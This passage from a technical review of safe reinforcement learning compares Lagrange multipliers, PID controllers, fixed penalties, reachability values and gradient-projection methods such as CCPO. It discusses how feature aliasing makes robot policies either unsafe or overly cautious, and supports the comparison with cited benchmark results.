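*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) had already tested a learned multiplier against fixed penalties. Its method, RCPO, subtracts the cost times the multiplier λ from the reward at every step and trains a single critic on the result. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest, so each learns while the slower ones stay nearly constant. The multiplier responds to the real constraint, which can be an average or a probability of failure, while the critic learns from a discounted sum of costs.

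Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the constraint. They assume that every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets the constraint, so an agent trying only to reduce cost could never get stuck at an unsafe policy. This is a strong assumption for a network whose features merge safe and dangerous states.

In tests on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, RCPO met the limit on three and exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points on the others. On a swimming robot, the only fixed penalty weight that met the limit was 100, which cut torque to 2.4% and reward to 11.7. RCPO used 24% torque and earned a reward of 72.7. On a humanoid, RCPO met the limit, but none of the four fixed weights did.

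The comparison favored the learned multiplier, however, because it included only four fixed weights: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, when the weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.1, torque fell from 41% to 14% and reward fell from 2,462 to about zero. A good weight may well lie in between. On a two-legged walker, the agent with no penalty already met the limit and got a reward of 3,364, compared with 592 for RCPO.

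### Controlling the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a problem in control engineering. The standard update responds to the accumulated excess cost, which engineers call integral control. They add two more terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × I + K_D × D)

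Here e is the current excess over the budget, I is its running total, and D is the latest increase in cost (zero if the cost fell). The designer chooses the three coefficients. In the two-route example, the proportional term shrinks as soon as the robot takes fewer risks, so the penalty weight starts to fall before the policy overshoots. The derivative term raises the penalty weight while the cost is still climbing.

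Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time, and less sensitivity to hyperparameters. *Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID multiplier and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that PID methods still need retuning for each environment, and proposes a different controller that adapts during training.

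The most thorough comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and compared the best weight for each cost limit with the standard and PID multipliers. These are the results for the point robot's four navigation tasks, averaged over ten training runs:

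| Task | Limit | Best fixed weight: reward / cost | Standard multiplier: reward / cost | PID multiplier: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
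| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The standard multiplier stayed within the limit in five of the eight cases and exceeded it only slightly in the other three. The other two methods each stayed within the limit in four cases, and the PID multiplier's cost on the stricter goal task was nearly three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues used only one setting of the PID coefficients, with the derivative term switched off, so this was not a full test of the controller.

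A good fixed weight therefore did about as well as a learned one, which supports the view that the value of the weight matters more than the method for setting it. But finding that weight took 250 training runs per task.

### The cost of finding the weight

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One of their examples is a classifier that must give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works, but a poor weight defines the wrong problem, which a poor step size does not.

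They also give a mathematical example in which every fixed penalty weight leads to one of two extremes, and the constrained optimum is never even tied for best. The duality theorem rules this out for a CMDP if every policy is available, but not for a network that can express only some of them. Plain multiplier updates fail to converge on this example, while a proportional-integral controller with enough damping finds the constrained optimum.

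Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. A budget of 25 is a public claim that anyone can check. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety requirement as surely as raising the budget would, but the change can pass for routine tuning. They still accept penalties for soft preferences with no clear threshold.

A defender of fixed penalties might reply that the designer can choose a weight far above any plausible shadow price. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. The first controller did no learning. It used a model to choose each action and was penalized only when a room left its comfort range. On 30 training scenarios, weights of 10,000 and 100,000 both matched a hard constraint almost exactly. On 48 new buildings,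 the weight of 100,000 still matched it, but the weight of 10,000 was 3.9% worse because the shadow price varied with building and climate. A weight of 3,000 was 7.5% worse on the training scenarios and 379% worse on the new buildings.

A high weight is harmless there because the penalty is zero inside the comfort range. In the two-route example, the penalty applies to any risk, however small, so a high weight makes the agent take the long route.

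Chen and colleagues then trained PPO on the same problem, and the fixed penalty failed even though its weight was almost four times the estimated shadow price. After 3 million steps, the agent's average discomfort was 13 times that of an agent with a learned multiplier. They suspect that the signal was too weak because all the rooms shared a single reward. The learned multiplier rose to between 50 and 61 times the original weight, which made violations stand out. The network's inputs included the predicted temperature violation in each room, so missing information probably doesn't explain the failure. The result is tentative because each method had only two long runs, but it suggests that an agent can need a much higher weight to learn safe behavior than is needed to make the optimum safe.

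### Rare disasters

A penalty on expected cost allows rare disasters, as does CPO's budget. *Saute RL* gives an example from a task where a car must reach goals. With the PID multiplier, the average cost was 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an unconstrained agent. But the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 68 without any constraint.

The natural reply is to penalize something other than the average cost. In the same experiment, a Lagrangian method based on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, had an average cost of 1.0 and a 99th percentile of 39. The Sauté method, which augments the state to keep every episode safe, had an average of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero. The objection therefore applies more to the usual practice of penalizing average cost than to penalties in general, although an agent still needs to experience or predict rare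 disasters before it can learn to avoid them.

### Timid agents

Tessler and colleagues note that the reward is usually small early in training, so a large fixed penalty may outweigh it and leave the agent stuck in overly cautious behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues add that large penalty weights make the gradient estimates noisier.

A multiplier that starts near zero gives the agent time to learn the task first, and dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the updates. PPO-Lagrangian's failure with Doggo shows that a learned multiplier isn't always enough. Lowering the penalty doesn't help either if the agent then exceeds its budget.

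### One price for different dangers

Some of the difficulty of setting λ may come from the features. Suppose the short route is icy on one day in ten, when the collision probability is 0.5, and perfectly safe on other days. The average collision probability is still 0.05, so a robot whose features don't represent ice faces the same choice as before. It can earn at most 8.78 within the budget, and only with a weight of almost exactly 40.8.

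A robot that can recognise ice takes the short route on dry days whatever the penalty weight λ. On icy days it compares 10 − 0.5λ with 8 − 0.001λ, and takes the long route once λ is above about 4. Any higher weight gives an average reward of 9.8 and a collision probability of 0.0001. The constrained optimum gives a slightly higher average reward of 9.88, because the budget allows some risk on icy days. With these better features, a designer could set the weight to 5 or 500 and get the same safe policy, so there would be much less to gain from learning the multiplier.

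## The view that the cost signal says too little about future danger

Update rules and penalties both rely on estimates of future cost, which the agent has to infer from past violations. Some researchers argue that these violations give the agent too little to learn from, and that training needs a number that rises as soon as a violation becomes unavoidable.

A limit on expected total cost makes the problem worse because, as Yu and colleagues point out, it spreads the danger of a single moment over a whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, since one that keeps a safe distance only on average can still crash.

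The signal also gets weaker as the agent improves. If the agent crashes in one episode out of ten, a batch of 30 episodes contains about three crashes. If it crashes in one episode out of a thousand, 97% of batches contain no crashes, and the costs in those batches don't show which actions nearly caused a crash. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes an update rule that should improve reward and cost together, reports this problem in the Goal and Push tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, where most updates contain little information about near misses.

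Looking a few steps ahead is not enough either. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller that had an exact model of a braking car but checked for collisions only over a short horizon. From some starting states the car crashed, even though earlier braking would have stopped it in time.

An exact cost critic would avoid much of this trouble. Yang and colleagues show that the expected future cost from a state is zero if and only if the state is in the policy's feasible set. The objection to cumulative cost is therefore partly about averaging and partly about how hard it is for a critic to estimate that cost accurately.

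### One cost label per crash

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, tested how much the timing of the cost signal matters. They trained driving agents on 5,000 recorded episodes of simulated highway traffic. Each unsafe recording stopped when the car first came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and only that step had a cost. The resulting critic predicted a high cost at the moment of violation and almost none elsewhere, even in states where the car was already dangerously close to other traffic.

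They then trained another network to predict, from the episode so far, whether it would end in a violation, and set each step's cost to the rise in that prediction. For example, a lane change that raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7 has a cost of 0.5. A correction at the last step keeps each episode's total cost the same, so the best policy does not change. The violation rate still fell about fivefold on highway driving and a robot-arm task, with no statistically significant loss of reward.

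This is good evidence that the timing of the cost signal matters, since the total costs stayed the same. The features may still be part of the problem, because the prediction network's input was the whole episode up to that point, and it may have used information that a single state's features lack. Gelo and colleagues also caution that the network finds correlations. It can identify a risky situation without identifying the action that caused it.

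### The worst moment ahead

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces the sum of future costs with the worst single moment. It needs a constraint function h(s) that is positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For a car approaching a wall, h can be minus the distance to the wall. The safety value of a state is the highest h that the policy will reach from there:

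V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t)

If this maximum is zero or below, the policy never violates the constraint. The feasible set therefore contains exactly the states with V_h(s) ≤ 0.

The car from the first section travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. From 30 metres away, full braking leaves 5 metres to spare, so V_h is −5. From 24 metres away, the car would need to travel 1 metre past the wall to stop, so V_h is +1. Under a gentler policy that needs 40 metres, V_h is +10 from 30 metres away. V_h shows the danger before the crash, and in the safe cases it also shows how much room is left.

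A critic can learn the safety value from single steps, because the worst moment is either now or later:

V_h(s) = max(h(s), V_h(s′))

Here s′ is the next state. Learning from this equation can go wrong if the critic starts with too high a value in a group of states that lead back to one another, because taking the maximum preserves the error. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, introduced a discounted formulation with a single solution, which reinforcement learning methods can find. Yu and colleagues use this version:

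V_h(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

Discounting gives the present more weight in the value, so a state that leads to a small violation in the distant future may look feasible. The error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

Yu and colleagues combined the safety value with a Lagrange multiplier that varies from state to state. On a simple two-dimensional system, the feasible set they learned closely matched the one they computed numerically. On a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while staying between two altitudes, their agent learned to track accurately without violations. An agent with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty earned more reward but kept breaking the altitude limits. However, their agent commits more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set.

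Reachability values are still widely used. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) applies them to agents that learn by acting, while *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) apply them to agents that learn from recorded data.

Their main requirement is a continuous measure such as distance. Suppose the agent only learns whether it has crashed, so that h is 1 after a crash and 0 before. Without discounting, V_h is then 1 in every state from which a crash is unavoidable, whether the crash is one step away or a hundred. The critic can separate feasible from infeasible states, but it gives an agent outside the feasible set no basis for preferring one action over another.

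### Steps to the first violation

The constraint decay function works with a yes-or-no signal. If the policy will first violate the constraint after N steps, the function is

F(x) = γ^N

If the policy never violates the constraint, F is 0. With γ = 0.9, F is 1 at the moment of violation, 0.9 one step before, 0.81 two steps before and 0.729 three steps before. An action that delays the violation from three steps to ten lowers F from 0.729 to 0.349, so F gives the agent some guidance even when it can no longer avoid the violation.

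An ordinary cost critic combines how soon a violation will come and how long it will last into one number. Three steps before a robot enters a hazard, its discounted future cost is 0.729 if the contact is brief and about 6.8 if it lasts 25 steps. The constraint decay function is 0.729 in both cases.

Yang and colleagues based an algorithm called feasible policy iteration on this idea. Inside the current policy's feasible set, the new policy maximises reward but must not leave the set. Outside it, the new policy ignores reward and minimises F. They prove that the feasible set never shrinks and that F converges to its optimum, so the set approaches the largest possible one. The proof assumes exact calculations, deterministic dynamics, and a finite number of states and actions.

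A neural network's prediction of F is unlikely to be exactly zero, so their neural-network version treats a state as feasible if the predicted F is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, for example, this would accept any state at least 230 steps from a violation. On four classic control tasks, the agent trained with this approximation had no violations from a grid of starting states, while CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the other methods in the comparison each had violations on at least one task.

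### The Constraint Aggregation Function

The Constraint Aggregation Function (CAF) of Hao and colleagues extends the constraint decay function to violations of different sizes and to several constraints at once. It starts from an instantaneous measure of danger:

s(x) = 1 − exp(−k × H(x))

H(x) combines the sizes of all current violations and is zero if there are none, while k sets the sensitivity. The result s(x) is therefore 0 in a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation gets worse. CAF then carries this danger back in time:

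F(x) = s(x) + γ × (1 − s(x)) × E[F(next x)]

The first term, s(x), is the danger in the current state. E[F(next x)] is the average F of the next state under the policy's choice of actions, and γ reduces the weight of distant danger. The factor 1 − s(x) works like a probability of survival, so a severe violation now leaves little weight for later ones. All violations along a path share a total weight of 1, which keeps F between 0 and 1. *CaT* (2024) uses a similar factor for legged robots, but applies it to the reward, so a larger violation removes a larger share of future reward.

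If s can only be 0 or 1 and the policy is deterministic, CAF equals the constraint decay function. For a state three steps from certain violation, the recursion gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729. If the violation is milder (s = 0.5) and the agent stays safe afterwards, F is about 0.36.

F is zero exactly on the feasible set. If x is feasible, the policy never violates a constraint from there, so s is 0 at every step and F(x) = 0. If x is not feasible, the policy first violates a constraint after some number of steps t. All earlier states have s = 0, so the survival factors up to that point are all 1. The violation therefore adds a positive term, γ^t × s, to the sum. No other term is negative, so F(x) > 0. If the policy chooses actions at random, F is zero when the probability of ever violating a constraint is zero.

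In practice the match is less exact. Hao and colleagues compute violations with a smooth approximation that gives safe states a small positive s, and these values add up. With γ = 0.99, a constant s of 0.001 gives an F of about 0.09, the same as for a state about 240 steps from certain violation. Hao and colleagues therefore draw the boundary at a small positive F instead of at zero.

Unlike reachability values, CAF in its exact form is zero throughout the feasible set, so it does not distinguish a car with 5 metres to spare from one with 50. The critic also still learns about danger mainly from violations, so although CAF makes better use of crashes, the critic has few of them to learn from.

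### When reward and risk gradients conflict

Even a perfect measure of risk may have no effect on the policy if the reward signal cancels it out. Let the gradient g_task be the direction in the space of the policy network's weights that raises expected reward fastest, and let the gradient g_risk be the direction that lowers the average F over starting states fastest. To estimate g_risk, Hao and colleagues compare each action's risk with the policy's average risk in that state, just as one compares rewards to estimate g_task.

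A small update improves an objective if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with that objective's gradient. If the angle between g_task and g_risk is itself greater than 90 degrees, the gradients conflict, and following either one alone makes the other objective worse. Consider a fixed mix of the two:

λ × g_task + (1 − λ) × g_risk

(Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not a Lagrange multiplier.) With c = −g_task · g_risk, the mix improves both objectives only if

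c / (‖g_task‖² + c) < λ < ‖g_risk‖² / (‖g_risk‖² + c)

Suppose g_task has length 10, g_risk has length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees (cosine −0.5). Then c = 5, and λ must lie between 5/105 (about 0.048) and 1/6 (about 0.167). An equal mix (λ = 0.5) is far outside this interval. Its inner product with g_risk is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, so it increases risk.

If risk is a penalty term, its weight has to be between 5 and 20 times the weight on reward. The range narrows to between 9 and about 11 times if the cosine is −0.9, and disappears if the gradients are exactly opposite. It also moves during training, so a weight that worked earlier may stop working.

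A defender of penalties could reply that not every update has to improve both objectives, since a Lagrangian method can let the cost rise for a while and correct it later. This reply is reasonable for a simulator but weaker for a robot learning on a real factory floor.

### Projecting the gradients

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called PCRPO that removes the conflict before combining the gradients. From each gradient it subtracts the part that points against the other:

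g_task⁺ = g_task + (c / ‖g_risk‖²) × g_risk

g_risk⁺ = g_risk + (c / ‖g_task‖²) × g_task

The first projected gradient is at right angles to g_risk, so following it raises reward without changing risk, to a first approximation. The second lowers risk without changing reward. PCRPO averages the two when the cost is near its limit. It only reduces cost when the cost is well above the limit, and only raises reward when the cost is well below the limit.

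Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO on several simulated walking robots. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, it stayed safe and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which struggled to stay safe. On a humanoid that had to stand up, a version that projected only one of the gradients did worse on both reward and safety. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) later used the angle between the gradients to decide how much data to collect, collecting less when the gradients agree.

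Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), by Hao and colleagues, uses the same projection but takes the risk gradient from CAF and chooses different weights:

g = (‖g_risk‖ × g_task⁺ + ‖g_task‖ × g_risk⁺) / (‖g_task‖ + ‖g_risk‖)

With the numbers above, g_task⁺ = g_task + 5 × g_risk, and g_risk⁺ = g_risk + 0.05 × g_task. These correspond to penalty weights of 5 and 20, and weights between them improve both objectives. PCRPO averages the two equally, which gives a weight of about 5.7, so its update is at 85 degrees to g_risk and barely reduces risk. CCPO's update has a weight of 10 and is at 60 degrees to each gradient.

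For any pair of conflicting gradients, CCPO's update points halfway between them, in the same direction as the update from a penalty whose weight is the ratio of their lengths. A supporter of the penalty view could fairly describe CCPO as a penalty method that recalculates its weight at every update. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight depends on the gradients and not on how far the agent is over budget.

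### What CCPO guarantees

Hao and colleagues prove that when the gradients conflict but are not exactly opposite, a single CCPO update with a step size below 1/(2L) raises expected reward and lowers the average F. Here L is an upper bound on how quickly either gradient can change as the policy's weights change. The limit on the step size does not depend on the gradients' lengths or the angle between them.

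The size of the improvement is proportional to the square of the sine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.75 at 120 degrees but only 0.0076 at 175 degrees. This matters most towards the end of training. At the best policy that only just meets a safety constraint, the two gradients normally point in exactly opposite directions, since otherwise some update could still improve both. When they are nearly opposite, CCPO follows g_risk alone.

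The proof assumes exact gradients, and therefore exact critics. It also assumes that the gradients never change abruptly (smoothness) and that the dynamics are deterministic, which excludes a car whose wheels sometimes slip. Even under these assumptions, the risk is an average over starting states, so an update may make some of them more dangerous.

A further theorem guarantees that CCPO comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible risk after a finite number of updates. It also requires the risk gradient to stay large enough until the risk is close to its minimum, so that training cannot stall at an unsafe policy. As with CPO's bound, the guarantee covers only policies that the network can express, so an agent trained with CCPO can still crash even when the guarantee holds.

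### Emergency braking and four robots

Hao and colleagues first tested CCPO on the braking problem from the first section. The task penalised braking effort, abrupt changes in acceleration, and speed. They trained five methods for 1,600 updates, tested each from the same 15 starting states, and compared the total penalty with the lowest achievable.

CCPO met the safety constraint from all 15 states, with a task penalty that averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also met the constraint from all 15, but its penalty averaged 39.44% above the optimum. Three other constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP, each failed to stop in time from at least one state. The boundary that CCPO's critic learned closely followed the true edge of the largest feasible set, except in regions the agent had rarely explored.

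They then used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards. The baselines included PCRPO and feasible region iteration (FRI), a relative of feasible policy iteration that uses the constraint decay function. The table gives the violation rate in percent and the reward for some of the methods, averaged over five training runs and the last tenth of training:

| Method | Point robot: violations / reward | Car: violations / reward | Doggo: violations / reward | Racecar: violations / reward |
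|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.91 / 23.72 | 0.48 / 28.61 | 0.30 / 25.06 | 4.49 / 13.86 |
| FRI | 4.78 / 18.09 | 6.56 / 30.71 | 8.29 / 10.06 | 83.55 / 25.86 |
| PCRPO | 42.79 / 22.03 | 11.88 / 24.87 | 16.82 / 8.78 | 6.62 / 15.24 |
| CPO | 50.17 / 22.37 | 46.89 / 12.68 | 4.79 / 25.67 | 26.12 / 17.70 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50 / 19.25 | 48.47 / 25.75 | 3.29 / 21.91 | 17.63 / 3.28 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and almost the lowest on the fourth. It usually gave up little reward to do this, but on the racecar task it earned less reward than CPO, PCRPO and FRI.

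The comparison with PCRPO is the most useful for judging the signal, because PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients but relies on ordinary costs. Its violation rate with the point robot was almost nine times CCPO's. FRI's 83.55% violation rate on the racecar task suggests that a feasibility signal is not enough by itself. Both comparisons are confounded, because PCRPO also weights the gradients differently and FRI uses a different underlying learning algorithm. An experiment that combined CAF with an ordinary update, or ordinary costs with CCPO's update, would show more clearly which part reduces violations.

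The violation rate may also favour CCPO. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is built around limits on expected total cost. A method designed to meet such a limit need not eliminate the remaining violations, whereas CCPO is designed to reduce risk throughout training. Some of the gap may therefore come from CCPO's stricter goal rather than a better signal.

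### The risk critic reads features too

Researchers who blame the features reply that CAF's critic is also a neural network. The equation for F describes the right answer, but the critic can learn it only if its features separate the states where the answer differs. The braking experiment hardly tests this, because distance and speed were the only inputs. An encoder that works from camera images has to extract the speed from them.

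Suppose again that the critic's encoder drops the car's speed. The car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and either brakes fully or coasts for 0.2 seconds. Braking leaves it 26.2 metres from the wall, and coasting 26.0 metres. More importantly, braking reduces its speed to 18.4 metres per second, but the critic cannot detect this. It predicts almost the same F after both actions, so the estimated benefit of braking is close to zero.

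*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost budget is zero. The cost model has not been trained on the unsafe event and predicts zero cost for both actions, so the agent chooses the unsafe one for its higher reward. The agent's Lagrange multiplier rises after every violation, but the penalty stays at zero because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero.

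The prediction in that example is missing because the data is missing, but features that merge the outcomes of the two actions would have the same effect. CCPO's projection would not help, because CCPO follows the reward gradient alone when the estimated risk gradient is close to zero. A defender of CAF can answer that a better risk signal may also teach the encoder to keep speed in its features, but then the explanation depends partly on the quality of those features.

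## The view that the features set the limit

Update rules, penalties and cost signals can change a policy only by changing its network's weights. If the encoder maps two states to the same features, changing the weights in the policy head cannot make the policy treat them differently. Researchers who think the features set the limit conclude that better update rules, penalties and cost signals help with such states only if they lead training to change the encoder.

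Nearly equal features also make it hard for a policy to treat two states differently. Suppose a policy should go fast with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in another. With the usual softmax output, the difference between the scores for "fast" and "slow" must change by about 4.4 from one state to the other. If a single feature differs by 1 between the states, it needs a weight of 4.4. If it differs by 0.01, it needs a weight of 440. When only the policy head learns, plain gradient descent also changes this score difference about 10,000 times more slowly in the second case.

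### Timid under a budget, dangerous under a penalty

Suppose an agent is in state A 90% of the time and in state B 10% of the time. Going fast earns a reward of 1 in both states but has a cost of 1 in B. Going slow has no reward or cost. The budget limits the average cost to 0.02 per decision.

If the features separate A from B, the best policy always goes fast in A, which earns 0.9. In B it goes fast 20% of the time, which uses up the budget (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and earns another 0.02. The total reward is 0.92.

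If the features merge A and B, the policy must go fast with the same probability p in both. Its cost is 0.1p, so p can be at most 0.2, and the agent earns only 0.2. It goes slow four times out of five in A, where there is no danger.

If a penalty of 5 per unit of cost replaces the budget, an agent that can recognise B goes slow there, because going fast is worth 1 − 5 = −4. For an agent that cannot recognise B, going fast is worth 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average, so it always goes fast, and its cost is 0.1, five times the budget.

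| Features | Budget of 0.02: reward / cost | Penalty of 5: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate A and B | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0 |
| Merge A and B | 0.20 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.10 |

The same aliasing makes the agent too cautious under a budget and unsafe under a penalty. With any penalty between 1 and 10, the first agent is perfectly safe, but the second goes fast everywhere. Above 10, the second agent always goes slow and gets no reward. A Lagrange multiplier would stay around 10, and an exact CPO update would stop at a reward of 0.2, because no policy on the merged features does better within the budget.

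A defender of budgets can fairly point out that the timid agent kept to its limit. It could do so because an agent measures its total cost from real episodes without relying on the features, although it does rely on them to estimate which actions cause the cost.

### The error in the critic

Suppose the critic's encoder maps two states to the same features, but their true future costs are c and c + D. The critic must then predict the same number, v, for both. Its two errors, |v − c| and |c + D − v|, add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. More data or a better training target cannot lower this bound while the two states have the same features.

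The dangerous state usually gets the larger error. A critic that minimises squared error predicts the average of the two costs, weighted by how often each state occurs. If the costs are 0 and 10, and the harmless state accounts for 90% of visits, the critic predicts 1 for both. It is off by 1 in the harmless state and by 9 in the dangerous one.

The simplest estimate of the cost advantage uses the critic twice:

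A_C(s, a) ≈ C(s, a) + γ × V_C(s′) − V_C(s)

An error in V_C(s), the prediction for the current state, shifts every action's estimated cost advantage equally, so it doesn't favour any action. An error in V_C(s′), the prediction for the next state, can hide the difference between actions, as it did for the braking car whose critic ignored speed. If braking leads to the harmless state and coasting to the dangerous one, with no immediate cost either way, the true cost advantages differ by 9.9 (at γ = 0.99), but the estimates are identical. CPO's bound assumes exact cost advantages, so it doesn't cover this error.

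An algorithm can rely less on the critic by first adding up the observed costs of several steps. This helps if the violation happens within those steps. If the crash is 12 steps away and the algorithm adds up only 5, the estimates stay equal as long as the critic cannot tell apart the states the agent has reached after those 5 steps.

### Merging states that differ only in cost

Some methods merge states on purpose. State abstraction groups states together to make a problem smaller without changing anything important about it, and, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) explains, the methods differ mainly in what they treat as important. Bisimulation is one of the strictest forms. By the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group only if, for every action a,

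r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a)

P(next state in G | s₁, a) = P(next state in G | s₂, a) for every group G

If two states are in the same group, each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. An agent that knows only which group its current state is in can still earn the highest possible reward.

Neither condition involves cost. In the example above, suppose that the next state is A or B with the same probabilities whatever the agent does. A and B then meet both conditions, so a perfect bisimulation merges them, and the best reward within the budget falls from 0.92 to 0.2. Safety Gym's hazard areas raise the same problem. They are marks on the floor that a robot can drive over without slowing down, so they affect its cost but not its reward or motion. An abstraction built from reward and dynamics could drop them, but it would keep the pillars, which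 block the robot's way.

The obvious fix is to add a third condition, C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a). Lesy, Troch and colleagues build safety into bisimulation with Safety-Aware Invariant Representations (SAIR), a method that learns from camera images. They tested it on a version of Safety-Gymnasium with changing colours and video backgrounds, and it outperformed existing safe reinforcement learning methods when the distractions changed during an episode. That benchmark mainly tests whether an encoder can ignore irrelevant detail, so the result is weaker evidence that SAIR keeps information about hazards that other encoders lose.

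A cost condition also needs data. If the agent has never gone fast in B, its records contain no difference in cost between A and B, so they give a learned bisimulation no basis for separating the two.

### When the observation lacks the information

An agent may treat a dangerous state like a harmless one because its observation lacks the information needed to tell them apart, because its encoder discards that information, or because its policy head doesn't use it. If the observation lacks the information, the agent needs another sensor or a memory of past observations. If the encoder discards it, the encoder needs different training, and if the policy head doesn't use it, the head needs to be trained with a better penalty, signal or data set.

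Much of the evidence on missing observations comes from latent safety filters. These use a world model, a network that encodes observations into features (the "latent" state) and predicts how the features will change after each action. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) computed Hamilton-Jacobi safety values on such features. Their filter checks each action the robot's ordinary policy proposes and replaces it if the predicted safety value is too low. They used the filter to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over objects.

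Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested these filters on a danger that is hard to see. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. One filter used only a colour camera, and another used both colour and infrared cameras. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate 85% of the time.

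The colour-only filter misjudged when to act. Its world model also predicted, in one recording where the robot lifted the wax safely, that lifting would cause overheating. A model that cannot distinguish hot wax from cool wax has trouble learning that lifting is safer than waiting, just as a critic with merged features cannot distinguish braking from coasting.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that took only colour images as input but had to predict infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though its features gave no better indication of whether the wax was already too hot. This filter tended to lift the pan earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with infrared. Features that fail to distinguish hot wax from cool wax are less dangerous when the same action is safe for both, but the robot sometimes acts sooner than it needs to.

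Their second task shows the switch from unsafe to overcautious behaviour on a real robot. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the constraint was not to spill any. With a full bottle, a colour-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then tightened each filter's threshold until it let through about 12% of spills. With either filter, the robot spilled rice from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but with an empty bottle the filter with touch allowed the pouring motion 60% of the time and the colour-only filter only 18%.

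To detect missing information before deployment, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the features whether a state was unsafe. In the wax task, features from colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, and features from infrared images removed about 80%. Accuracy understated this gap, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared. Because the classifier receives only the features, a low score doesn't show whether the information was missing from the image or dropped by the encoder.

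Sometimes the missing information is in earlier observations. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) studies agents that must work out which of several tasks they face. It defines safety over both the physical state and the agent's belief, which is the probability the agent assigns to each task. A robot at a given position and speed may be safe if the floor has gripped well so far, but unsafe if the robot has just slipped. Li and colleagues therefore use an encoder that infers the task from the agent's recent history.

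### When the encoder discards the information

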